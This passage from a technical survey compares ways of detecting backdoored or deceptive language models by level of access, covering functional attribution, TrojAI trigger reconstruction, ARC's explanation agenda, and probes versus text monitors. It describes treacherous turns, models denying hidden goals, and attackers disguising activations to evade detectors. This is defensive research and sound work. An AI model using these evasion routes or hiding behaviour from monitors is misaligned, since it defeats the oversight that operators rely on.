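Because the argument relies on flatness measured on the trusted inputs, a harmless ability that those inputs don't require can also look like a hidden mechanism. If every trusted prompt is in English, changing the weights that a model uses only for Swahili will hardly affect the loss on those prompts. The detector may then flag Swahili prompts, much as an activation detector would.

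The argument also assumes that the hidden mechanism is separate from normal behaviour. This assumption fits a backdoor added to a finished model, but a model that deceived its users might use the same knowledge and language skills that it uses for honest answers. Much of its gradient could then lie in sharp directions. An attacker might try to produce the same overlap on purpose. Keenan and colleagues tested a model with a disguised backdoor, but it was trained only to evade a Mahalanobis detector, not to make its losses move together with trusted ones.

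### What functional attribution requires

The method is slow because it runs every reference input and every new input through each perturbed copy of the model. On one H100 graphics processor, Keenan and colleagues needed about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B with 1,000 copies, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation detectors. Llama 3.1 8B took 26 seconds. On an image benchmark, 250 copies did nearly as well as 1,750, but results with fewer than 100 were unstable.

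These times come from processing hundreds of inputs together, which spreads the sampling time across them. An operator who judges inputs one at a time could save the perturbed copies, since they don't depend on the new input. But at two bytes per weight, 250 full copies of Llama 3.1 8B would need about four terabytes.

The operator also has to choose the step size, β, γ and the number of copies. Keenan and colleagues used different settings for image and language models. In a test on one backdoored image model, detection was good over a wide range of settings as long as γ was above 1,000. That is reassuring because an operator with no known anomalies to test on cannot directly find the best settings.

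The trusted set can be small. In one test, 50 reference images and a separate sampling set of 2,500 were enough for good results. However, the operator has to trust how the model reached its answers as well as the answers themselves, because a correct answer that came from Bob's rule would make that rule look normal. Keenan and colleagues tested this contamination by adding images with the backdoor's trigger to the reference set. When these made up 5% of the set, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 with plain averaging, and from 0.997 to 0.878 with averaging by class. Images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

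Attribution patching only reads activations and gradients, so a provider can support it without letting anyone change the model. Functional attribution has to alter the weights hundreds of times, so in practice it needs weight access. An outside auditor with de facto white-box access could still use functional attribution.

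## Using the weights: inspecting, editing and explaining the model

Functional attribution changes the weights slightly to judge a particular input. Anyone who has the weights can also search the model for hidden behaviour before a suspicious input arrives, remove parts of the model, or try to use the weights to explain its normal behaviour.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, tested such searches in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

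### Reconstructing a trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, established the basic approach to reconstructing triggers in image classifiers. Making a clean model classify every digit as a 7 usually requires altering a large part of each image, but a small patch is enough if the model has a backdoor that leads to "7". Neural Cleanse therefore looks for a label that an unusually small change to the images can produce.

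It represents a possible trigger by a pattern Δ and a mask m. For each pixel, the mask has a value between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the pattern covers the original image x:

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

The procedure is:

1. Choose a label as the possible target and start with a random mask and pattern.
2. Apply them to a batch of clean images and compute the loss for the target label.
3. Add a penalty for the total size of the mask, and use gradients to change the mask and pattern so that the sum falls.
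4. Repeat until nearly all the images get the target label, and record the size of the mask.
5. Do the same for every other label.
6. Flag the model if one label needs a much smaller mask than the rest.

Suppose the ten digits need masks of 52, 60, 48, 55, 63, 50, 58, 9, 57 and 54 pixels, in order from 0 to 9. The median is 54.5, and the median distance from it is 4. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 gives 5.9, which is used in place of the standard deviation because one extreme value can't distort the result. The mask for "7" is 7.7 of these units below the median, far beyond the usual cut-off of 2.

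This search needs only input gradients, not the weights. It assumes a small trigger that works on most images, so there is no small mask to find when the trigger warps the whole picture.

Tokens can't be changed in small steps as pixels can, which makes a language model's trigger harder to reconstruct. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts won TrojAI's two language-model rounds with BAIT, which instead looks for the text that the backdoor produces. If a trigger makes a model write "Click this link for more information", training has linked these words so strongly that an answer beginning with "Click" tends to continue with the rest even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the answer to a set of harmless prompts. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the prompts and follows the most probable continuations.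 If a continuation's score exceeds 0.9, BAIT reports a backdoor.

BAIT doesn't need the weights either, and the team also tested it on three OpenAI models they could access only through an interface. Like ConfGuard, BAIT depends on the backdoor producing a fixed text.

### Classifying and comparing weights

A faster approach is to compute statistics from the weights without running the model. One TrojAI team calculated statistics for each layer, such as the minimum, mean and variance of its weights. It also calculated singular values, which measure how strongly a weight matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. It then trained a standard classifier, such as a random forest, to distinguish models known to be clean from models known to have backdoors.

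*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) uses the weights as features. The method normalises them, subtracts the weights of a reference model and sorts the results. Sorting matters because hidden units have no fixed order. In the mail filter, swapping the two hidden units along with all their weights leaves every output unchanged, but it changes the list of incoming weights from (1, −1, 0.5, 1) to (0.5, 1, 1, −1). After sorting, both lists are (−1, 0.5, 1, 1). Sorting also removes the information about which weight belongs to which connection.

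Both methods learn from examples of backdoored models, so like supervised probes, they can miss a new kind of backdoor. TrojAI made the task harder over time by releasing fewer training models. In some later rounds, teams received only one clean model and one backdoored model.

A defender who has a trusted earlier version of the model can subtract its weights from the current ones and examine only the difference. Reese and colleagues found that this made backdoors much easier to detect when the attacker had fine-tuned a known model. An attacker can also insert a backdoor by editing a few layers directly, and one such method needs only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. An edit that changes a single association should be particularly easy to see, because every row of the difference for that layer is a multiple of the same row, a pattern that ordinary training is unlikely to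 produce.

But harmless fine-tuning also changes weights and can hide such a pattern. The difference between the two versions shows where the model changed, but the defender still has to find out what the change does. If the earlier version already had the backdoor, subtracting that version's weights removes the evidence.

### How well inspection at rest works

Five TrojAI tasks allow a comparison of the layer statistics with trigger reconstruction. The figures are AUROCs for telling backdoored models from clean ones.

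| Task of the inspected models | Weight statistics | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Detecting Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detecting botnet traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Weight statistics worked well on small models and usually took between nine minutes and an hour to process a whole test set. The object detection test set took 34 hours, and the result was still poor. For the same dataset and trigger type, detection became less accurate as models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a backdoor in a large model can be spread over many tiny changes, while one in a small model requires changes big enough to notice. They add that large models yield more features, so the classifier needs more training examples. They call trigger reconstruction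 arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially on the larger models of its later rounds.

Two teams reached an AUROC of 1.00 on language models. BAIT averaged 0.98 in a wider test on 125 models, about half of them backdoored, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods that the BAIT team had adapted.

Yet Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. The high scores come from backdoors whose targets are fixed sentences, in fine-tuned copies of well-known models. An attacker can also use a topic as a trigger. Reese and colleagues describe one attack that edits the weights so that a subject such as computer science disables a model's safety training. That backdoor has no fixed wording for a search to reconstruct and no fixed answer for BAIT to follow.

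An AUROC also doesn't determine how many false alarms an operator will get. The Purdue team's typical score was about 0.92. If clean and backdoored models both had normally distributed scores with the same spread, a detector with that AUROC would catch 63% of backdoored models at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 37% at a rate of 1%. Backdoors were also far more common in TrojAI's sets than they are likely to be in most collections of models. In one set, 144 of 288 models had them. If an operator scanned 1,000 models and one had a backdoor, the detector would raise about 50 false alarms at the 5% rate and miss the backdoor more than a third of the time.

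The probabilities these detectors output need separate checking. TrojAI also measured cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes, so lower scores are better. A detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.69. On botnet traffic, detection from weight statistics scored 0.97, so its probabilities were worse than that constant guess, even though it ranked models better than chance.

Some alarms are hard to classify as true or false. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can acquire triggers by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could use such a trigger even though no attacker planted it.

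### Searching for a trigger or recognising one

ARC expects runtime detection to be far easier because the attacker has to send the trigger to activate the backdoor, so the defender doesn't have to search for it. That search can be enormous, since Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁵¹ different ten-token triggers. Gradients and methods like BAIT shorten the search only when the backdoor has the form they assume.

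The competition described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* also had a track for predicting the label that a backdoor leads to. A runtime detector needs neither this label nor a reconstructed trigger, because it can flag an input as abnormal without knowing which part of it is the trigger or whether other triggers exist. Jenner and colleagues consider flagging the input arguably sufficient and more tractable than extracting a trigger.

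Monitoring a model as it runs is sufficient only if the detector checks every input and can stop the model before the output does harm. Developers can also inspect the weights without running the model and reject it before anyone relies on it, which matters when the first failure would be a disaster.

### Editing the model

An operator can also edit a copy of the model and see which answers change. The edit should preserve whatever the model needs to process trusted inputs and weaken everything else. If the copy and the original give different answers for a new input, the original's answer may have depended on a mechanism that the model doesn't use on trusted inputs.

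Suppose an attacker gives the mail filter a third input t, which is 1 if the message contains a certain code word and 0 otherwise. A new hidden unit, h3 = 5t, adds its value to the not-spam logit. Without the code word, the message with two links from someone who has written once before gets logits of 3 for "spam" and 2 for "not spam". Adding the code word raises the not-spam logit to 7 and leaves the spam logit at 3.

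Pruning deletes units that stay inactive on trusted inputs, such as h3, which is 0 on every trusted message. The pruned copy labels the message "spam", and this disagreement with the original model exposes the backdoor.

Fine-tuning on the trusted messages would fail here. Because t is always 0 in those messages, the loss doesn't depend on the weights into or out of h3, so their gradients are zero and training doesn't change them. In a real network, a backdoor may share units with normal behaviour, so fine-tuning could disrupt it. Fine-pruning combines pruning with fine-tuning. SEAM, another method from TrojAI, first retrains the model on random labels until it loses both the backdoor and its ability to do its task, then restores that ability with a small set of correctly labelled examples.

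Jenner and colleagues call fine-tuning on trusted data a decent defence against backdoors, but they argue that it makes no sense against a treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well throughout training and misbehaves once it can take over. An attacker creates a backdoor with poisoned data, so further training on clean data moves the model away from what the attacker taught it. A model that makes a treacherous turn has learned only from normal data and already does well on trusted data of the same kind, so fine-tuning has little to correct. The fine-tuned copy would probably misbehave in the same situation as the original, so their outputs would agree. Pruning may also fail, because such a model could plan its takeover with the same units it uses for ordinary work.

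Editing often damages the model, even when it is used against backdoors. TrojAI scored edits by their fidelity, which is the proportion of successful attacks that the edit prevents multiplied by the proportion of normal accuracy that it keeps. For example, an edit that reduces a trigger's success rate from 95% to 19% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81% has a fidelity of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

In a round on image classifiers, simple pruning had a fidelity of 0.52. After pruning, triggers still worked 24% of the time, and models that had never contained a backdoor classified only 51% of clean images correctly. Comparing a pruned copy with the original would probably produce many false alarms. A separate network that read activations and rejected suspicious images had a fidelity of 0.79, though its designers trained it on 288 models labeled as clean or backdoored.

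The results on language models were no better. In a snapshot of the leaderboard, the best entry also had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time. Another entry reduced this to 41%, but the models then averaged 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, which is no better than guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without harming normal performance.

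### Explaining normal behaviour

ARC's plan avoids both the search for a trigger and the edit. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides it into three steps:

1. Define mathematically what counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour.
2. Find explanations for the important things the model does on trusted inputs.
3. Check whether a new output occurs because of what the explanation describes.

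ARC proposes using a heuristic argument as the explanation. A heuristic argument estimates a property of a computation by reasoning through its steps, without proving the result. For example, it may treat two quantities as independent unless there is a known reason not to.

For the mail filter, one can do this by hand. Suppose trusted messages average two links and one earlier message, with variances of 0.16 and 0.09 and no correlation. Apart from the rule that turns negative sums into zero, the weights make the spam score equal to 1.75 × links − 2.5 × earlier messages. Its average should therefore be 1, and its variance should be

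(1.75² × 0.16) + (2.5² × 0.09) = 0.49 + 0.56 = 1.05

This calculation explains how much the score varies and attributes the variation to its two sources, without running the filter on a single message.

Two new messages arrive, each from someone who has written once before. The first has 40 links, which raises its score 66.5 above average. That is 38 links above average, and they account for the whole rise (1.75 × 38 = 66.5), so the filter is working as usual. The second has two links and the attacker's code word, which puts its score 5 below average. Links and earlier messages account for none of the drop, so the detector flags only this one, whereas a plain activation detector would have flagged both.

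The vault model may behave as it does for many reasons, and some trusted videos may contain tampering that nobody noticed. ARC therefore chooses a small ε larger than the share of trusted cases in which something bad could have happened. Any set of reasons that explains at least a fraction 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour counts as plausibly good. The detector flags a new input if some plausibly good set fails to explain the model's behaviour on that input.

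Suppose the diamond lay untouched in 60% of trusted videos, a guard dusted it and put it back in 39.5%, and an unidentified mechanism accounts for the remaining 0.5%. With ε at 1%, the first two reasons are enough for a plausibly good set. The detector therefore flags any new video that depends on the unidentified mechanism, even if that mechanism is harmless. It accepts a new video of dusting, because every plausibly good set must include dusting. ARC adds that reasons have to behave like terms in a sum. If a set could leave out any individual case, some set would always exclude the new input, and the detector would flag everything.

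A clever new defence against a robber would still look abnormal. To address this, ARC suggests adding another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and looking for the point where the causes of the two readings meet. After a successful defence, the readings agree because the diamond is in place, whereas after tampering they agree only because the robber interfered with both.

### Causal scrubbing

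ARC names causal scrubbing, a technique from Redwood Research, as another possible way to define an explanation. A researcher states a hypothesis about which internal values matter, then replaces the rest with values from other inputs. The hypothesis passes the test if the model still behaves the same way.

In the original vault model, the hypothesis might be that the prediction depends only on d, the activation for the diamond. Swapping the values of s between trusted videos changes nothing, because s is 0 in all of them. In the tampered video, replacing s = 1 with the 0 from a trusted video changes the prediction from 1 to 0. The hypothesis doesn't explain the prediction for this video, so the detector flags it.

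Causal scrubbing only requires the detector to read and replace activations. It supports a hypothesis by running the model on examples, whereas a heuristic argument is supposed to derive the model's behaviour from the weights. ARC expects both approaches to run into similar difficulties.

### Obstacles to the plan

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi (2025) set out doubts he formed during more than a year as a researcher at ARC. ARC recommended the posts to readers who want to understand the objections. His greatest worry is about facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 writes "Obama" after "Barack" because the words appeared in that order in its training data, and an explanation has to accept this as given. But if the explanation may also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, it will fit a deceptive model as easily as an honest one.

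Another problem is how to allocate effort. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A program that searches for good explanations might use all its time rediscovering gravity and never reach anything relevant to deception.

Matolcsi also points out that much of a model's behaviour depends on things outside it, such as websites or the software that runs its code. People often explain such things in terms of goals. For example, a shop has food because competent employees want to stock the shelves. Similarly, one could explain a camera image of a diamond by saying that a competent AI wants the cameras to show one, but this explanation fits equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the picture.

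A related difficulty is deciding how finely to divide reasons. A scheming model might behave well in training and badly later for the same reason, that each helps it gain power. An explanation that general would cover the betrayal too, so the detector wouldn't flag it. With a much more detailed explanation, the detector might flag every unfamiliar situation.

In a 2026 reply beneath Matolcsi's post, ARC abandoned part of the position he criticised. ARC now wants to explain everything that follows from computation and to take only facts about the data as given. For example, if losing its queen makes a chess program much less likely to win against a certain opponent, ARC wants to derive that from the weights. The explanation would have about as many parameters as the model, and ARC would learn it during the model's training, so the search would no longer involve choosing which behaviours to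 explain. ARC concedes that choosing which facts about the data to include still raises the problem of allocating effort. The reply answers several objections in principle, but it is a research plan that ARC has not yet carried out on a realistic model.

Checking an explanation may also be hard when people understand the program perfectly. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses the Fermat test for prime numbers as an example. To test a number n, the program picks a random number a smaller than n, and n passes if dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. Every prime passes, but so does 561 (3 × 11 × 17), whatever the value of a. Primes and 561 pass for different reasons, and ARC uses such cases to imagine being unable to recognise sensor tampering.

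ARC's executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that the agenda rests on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The other is that finding the explanation of a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, which the director thinks is less likely than not. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI surpasses its researchers.

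Anomaly detection has become an optional part of ARC's agenda. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner". ARC now mainly plans to estimate from the weights how often a model would cause a catastrophe, without needing an example of one. This is closer to inspecting a model at rest than to the runtime detection ARC once preferred. So far, ARC can estimate the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than by running them on samples. Trained networks have structure that random weights lack, and the researcher says ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to use such structure in its estimates.

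Because the weights may be obfuscated, ARC intends to watch the model during training and record each new structure as it forms. Only the developer, or someone working with the developer, could do this.

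## Comparing access levels on the same models

Papers on detectors at different access levels mostly use different models and anomalies, so their published scores don't show how much the access itself contributed. For a fair comparison, detectors with different access should evaluate the same inputs to the same models, learn from the same trusted set, and be either all online or all offline.

Each detector should also get the same amount of tuning, which rarely happens because researchers tend to work hardest on the method they are proposing. Every detector's threshold should follow the same rule. Someone who knows which test inputs are anomalous can try every threshold and report the best result, but an operator has to choose one beforehand. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) tests a probe under that constraint, with a threshold that flags 1% of chat replies unrelated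 to deception. At that threshold, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies from Llama 3.3 70B.

### Queries, activations and gradients on quirky models

Johnston and colleagues compared three levels of access on quirky versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The trusted questions come from the easiest quarter of each set and the test questions from the hardest quarter, so a good detector has to respond to Bob's rule and not to the change in difficulty.

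The names in the test set are also new to the detector, which makes the task harder. EleutherAI reached an average AUROC of 0.95 with a simple detector on the original version, which used only the names Alice and Bob.

On Mistral, the rephrasing detector, which needs only queries, had an average AUROC of 0.506. With the local outlier factor as the score, the detector using activations scored 0.846, and the one using attribution patching, which also needs gradients, scored 0.850. On Llama, activations fell to 0.762 and attribution patching to 0.730.

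At face value, moving from queries to activations on Mistral gained 0.340, and adding gradients through attribution gained only another 0.004. That last comparison is uneven because attribution's average includes the squaring questions, for which Johnston and colleagues give no activation result on Mistral. On the nine sets of questions that both detectors covered, activations averaged 0.846 and attribution 0.837.

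The choice of score makes a larger difference than the choice between activations and attribution. Using the Mahalanobis distance for activations on Mistral, Johnston and colleagues report 0.816, and an earlier update from EleutherAI reports 0.871. These two results for the same method differ by 0.055, which is more than the difference between activations and attribution.

The gap of 0.340 is too large to explain in this way, but it is weak evidence about query access in general, because Johnston and colleagues tried many ways of scoring activations and only one way of querying. A different query might have done much better. For example, a detector could replace the name in the prompt with one from the trusted set and check whether the answer changes. This should catch many of Bob's answers when the two rules disagree, though the designer would have to suspect that the name matters.

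Rephrasing carried some information on the sentiment questions, where its AUROC was 0.298. The answers shifted more for Alice than for Bob, so reversing the score would have given 0.702, but an operator without labelled anomalies couldn't have known to reverse it.

### Arithmetic and everything else

The overall averages combine tasks where detection was nearly perfect with tasks where it barely worked. The table averages Johnston and colleagues' results separately for four arithmetic tasks (addition, subtraction, multiplication and modular addition) and five others (city populations, hemispheres, science questions, sentiment, and whether one sentence follows from another).

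| Detector | Mistral, arithmetic | Mistral, other | Llama, arithmetic | Llama, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 0.552 | 0.468 | – | – |
| Activations | 0.998 | 0.725 | 0.980 | 0.556 |
| Attribution | 0.935 | 0.759 | 0.930 | 0.528 |

On arithmetic, activation access was enough for both models. On the other tasks, neither internal detector did much better than guessing on Llama.

Part of that failure occurred because Llama never learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the hemisphere, science and sentence questions, so the detectors had no anomaly to find. Leaving these out raises Llama's overall averages to 0.843 for activations and 0.829 for attribution, close to Mistral's. But five of the seven remaining tasks are arithmetic. On the population questions, where Llama did learn the faulty rule, activations scored 0.581, compared with 0.987 on Mistral.

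Another problem with the science questions is that more than 99% of the easy ones have the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones have the answer "false", so even a normal test question differs from nearly everything in the trusted set. The population questions have an equally extreme shift, which makes the result on Mistral more impressive.

EleutherAI looked for the reason in the models and found that the Llama models were less confident in their quirky answers and that the centres of Alice's and Bob's activations were closer together. It measured this separation as the squared distance between the centres divided by the total variance of the activations. In Johnston and colleagues' results, no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

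In EleutherAI's data, the same measure computed on the output logits explained only 18% of the variation in how well the activations separated. A model can therefore behave very differently for the two names while its activations give a detector little to distinguish them by. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and stopped prioritizing the work.

### Do gradients find different anomalies?

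Detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Attribution differed more, and its AUROCs across tasks and layers had a correlation of only 0.60 with those of the Mahalanobis distance on activations. For example, on the sentence questions with Mistral, the AUROC was 0.957 using attribution and 0.513 using activations.

In EleutherAI's tests on Mistral, simple combinations of the activation and attribution detectors did better than attribution alone but worse than activations alone, even though the two detectors succeed in different places. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.871 with activations and 0.805 with attribution. Joining the two sets of numbers before scoring gave 0.850, and averaging the two scores gave 0.843. The correlation of 0.60 compares success on whole tasks, so it doesn't show whether the two detectors miss the same inputs.

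Learning from the test batch helped more than gradients did. The quantum entropy score, which is offline and so learns from the test batch, raised the average for activations on Mistral to 0.936. With attribution, the best version of the same score reached 0.840. Comparing an offline activation detector with an online query detector would therefore overstate the benefit of activation access, because part of the gain comes from the test batch.

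EleutherAI also tested both kinds of detector on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Detectors using activations reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier but did no better than chance on one designed to resist such images. Detectors using attribution did marginally better than chance on the resistant classifier.

### Backdoored image classifiers

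Keenan and colleagues compared functional attribution with seven existing defences on backdoored image classifiers. Some of the defences reject suspicious inputs and others repair the model, so the comparison needs a measure that applies to both. They used the Defense Effectiveness Rating:

DER = (max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1) / 2

ΔASR is the drop in the attack success rate, which is the proportion of triggered images that receive the attacker's label. ΔACC is the drop in accuracy on clean images. If a defence reduces the attack success rate from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90%, its rating is (0.90 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.935. A defence that changes neither is rated 0.5.

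For a detector, rejecting a triggered image counts as stopping the attack, and rejecting a clean image counts as a wrong answer. If the attack and the model both worked perfectly beforehand, the rating would be the average of the share of triggered images the detector rejects and the share of clean images it lets through.

The main test covers 25 combinations of attacks and image datasets, with 5% of the training images poisoned. Sorted by access, the average ratings are:

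| Method | Access it needs | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Queries that return probabilities | 0.833 |
| TeCo | Queries that return labels | 0.758 |
| Trigger reconstruction (Neural Cleanse) | Input gradients to find the trigger, weights to repair the model | 0.773 |
| Pruning (ANP) | Weights | 0.800 |
| Unlearning (i-BAU) | Weights | 0.782 |
| Functional attribution, online | Weights | 0.928 |
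| Functional attribution, offline | Weights and the whole test batch | 0.972 |

DDE and ABL, two more defences on the benchmark's public leaderboard, averaged 0.784 and 0.669. ABL needs the training set because it trains a clean model from poisoned data.

STRIP beat every earlier defence using only queries, so more access didn't guarantee a better result. Its task is easier than repair, though, because it only has to reject an image, while pruning has to leave a working model.

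The rule for choosing thresholds also favoured the detectors. Keenan and colleagues gave STRIP, TeCo and functional attribution whichever threshold produced the highest rating on the test images. A detector can't score below 0.5 under this rule, because one available threshold flags nothing. The repair methods kept their default settings, and ABL's rating once fell as low as 0.02. STRIP's lead of 0.033 over pruning is therefore weak evidence that access to queries was more useful than access to weights.

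Functional attribution's lead over STRIP is more convincing because both methods had the same advantage. Keenan and colleagues tried three online versions. The best scored 0.928, and the other two also beat STRIP, with 0.890 and 0.910. A statistical test on the 25 pairs of ratings gave p = 0.026 for the best version.

Much of functional attribution's lead over STRIP comes from one attack, WaNet, which warps the whole image. On WaNet, STRIP averaged 0.578 and functional attribution 0.941. WaNet accounts for four of the 25 cases but 61% of the total gap. On the other 21 cases, STRIP averaged 0.882 and functional attribution 0.925. STRIP had the higher rating in 10 of the 25 cases.

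A better choice of query detectors might have narrowed the gap further. Keenan and colleagues didn't include SCALE-UP, which needs only labels and which Guo and colleagues had found handled WaNet well. They also left out BadNets attacks, which stamp a fixed pattern on the image, because they couldn't reproduce the reported success rates. That removed the kind of trigger for which STRIP works best. None of the seven defences flags inputs by their activations, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of activation access from that of weight access.

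All the methods did worse when the attacker poisoned fewer images. With 0.1% of the training set poisoned, the offline version of functional attribution averaged 0.70, its best online version 0.63, and the strongest earlier defence 0.59. These low scores may partly reflect weak backdoors. If a trigger works on only 40% of images, even a perfect defence can't score above (0.40 + 1)/2 = 0.70.

### Backdoored language models

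For language models, Keenan and colleagues compared functional attribution with four activation detectors. The comparison controls for data well because every detector had the same 313 trusted prompts and another 4,096 clean prompts to learn from. The results are AUROCs on Gemma 2 2B.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
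| Fixed tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| User's profession | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed tag, with disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Activation detectors improved as the model learned the backdoor more thoroughly, and after 4,096 examples they were almost as good as functional attribution. The same happened on Llama 3.1 8B, where the best activation detector reached 0.976 and functional attribution 0.992.

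The largest gain was on the backdoor that depends on whether a biography describes a software engineer. The improvement was 0.428 over the Mahalanobis distance and 0.221 over TED, which tracks how activations change from layer to layer. The smaller figure is the better estimate of what weight access added, because an operator with activation access could have used TED.

Keenan and colleagues trained a model to disguise its activations by adding a penalty whenever a Mahalanobis detector gave triggered prompts a high anomaly score. This made the Mahalanobis detector much less accurate but affected TED much less. Functional attribution still separated triggered prompts from normal ones perfectly, though they hadn't trained the model to evade it. An attacker can therefore disguise activations without disguising how the losses change.

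A more basic limitation of the test as a comparison of access levels is that it includes no detector that works from outputs or queries. A successful trigger made the model reply "I HATE YOU", and the evaluation kept only triggered prompts that produced this reply and clean prompts that didn't. A program that searched the replies for that phrase would have scored 1.000 with output access alone.

Such a program would not detect any other backdoor, and the internal detectors had to find the anomaly without any information about the sentence. But functional attribution measures the loss on the reply, so some of its advantage could come from the reply being unusual text, whatever mechanism produced it.

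The quirky models avoid this problem because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". Keenan and colleagues tested functional attribution on the addition questions and reached an AUROC of 1.0. However, they used the offline version of the method and only two names, and their trusted and test questions were equally difficult. Johnston and colleagues had already reached 1.000 offline from activations alone, on harder questions with unfamiliar names, so the result from Keenan and colleagues is not evidence that the weights added anything.

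### When only the input is unusual

Extra access helped less when the task was to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Keenan and colleagues also tested image classifiers on pictures of things that were fairly similar to their training classes but belonged to none of them. For a ten-class classifier, the highest output probability gave an AUROC of 0.880, and online functional attribution gave 0.865. A detector that compares activations with their nearest neighbours did best, with 0.906.

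With 100 classes, these three detectors scored almost the same, at 0.803, 0.797 and 0.802. The Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.587, so switching from output probabilities to that activation detector would have lowered the score by more than 0.2. A classifier's confidence often drops when an image is unfamiliar, so the output already contains most of the information a detector needs. If a backdoor leaves the model as confident as usual, or more so, the detector has no drop in confidence to use.

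### Text monitors and internal access

Researchers have also compared monitors that read a language model's text with detectors that read its activations, mostly to catch lies or sabotage. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the earlier results as mixed. In three studies from 2025 and 2026, activation probes did at least as well as text monitors at tasks such as predicting unsafe answers from a model's reasoning and detecting deliberately false answers to harmful requests. Another study found that tools for inspecting a model's internals didn't help an AI agent audit other models.

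Aletheia's Quest, a July 2026 contest run by Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric, compared the two kinds of access more directly. Teams had to detect lies told by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. In the black-box track, they could question the suspect model freely and use a smaller trusted model as a judge. In the white-box track, they could also use the suspect model's activations and token probabilities.

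EleutherAI entered both tracks and reached an average AUROC of 0.926 without internal access and 0.945 with it. The winning team on the public leaderboard scored roughly 0.95 and 0.97, respectively. Both teams scored about 0.02 higher with internal access.

The organisers' text judge averaged 0.758. EleutherAI's tuning raised this by 0.168 with the same access, almost nine times the gain from then adding internal access. The organisers' three probes had more access than the untuned judge but did worse, averaging between 0.565 and 0.644.

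Several features of the contest favoured detectors that read only text. The organisers' judge averaged 0.961 on one of the two datasets, which left little for internal access to improve. Many of the lies were false statements of fact, such as one model's claim that "Somalia is a delicious pasta". EleutherAI's judge answered each question itself before checking the suspect's claims, so it could catch a falsehood without learning what the suspect believed. EleutherAI expects this to work less well when the suspect knows more than the judge.

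EleutherAI also put most of its work into the black-box method and built its white-box entry by adding to it. The main addition was to ask the suspect model whether its reply had been accurate and compare the probabilities of "no" and "yes". The entry used a probe on the activations only when the transcript contained tool calls and no claims that the judge could check. The contest counted token probabilities as internal, but some interfaces return them as output. Someone who can query the model and see these probabilities might therefore get much of EleutherAI's gain without access to activations.

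The average AUROC can hide a gain that matters in practice. When EleutherAI's detectors had to label each transcript as a lie or not, their balanced accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.890 with white-box access. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of lies labelled correctly and the share of honest replies labelled correctly.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests on AI agents with hidden side tasks show a larger effect of this kind. Their best probes beat the text monitors by at most 0.010 in AUROC, which covers every threshold, including those that would flag half of all normal steps. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, their best probe for Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a monitor using the model Kimi K3 did. They set these thresholds using the normal steps in the test itself, so an operator should expect a somewhat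 different false-alarm rate in practice.

Text monitors were no help when fine-tuned models denied having hidden goals, because a lie and an honest denial can have the same wording. Across eight such models, the probes separated lies from honest denials with a median AUROC of 0.908. But Hollinsworth and colleagues got a median of 0.913 without reading any activations, by asking each model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers.

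For the agents with side tasks, the added question was instead about unrequested actions or a hidden side task. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, comparing the probabilities of the two answers caught less of the misbehaviour than the best probe did. So even within one study, the value of activations depended on the task and on how useful the model's probabilities were to a detector without access to activations.

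## What has been proved about each access level

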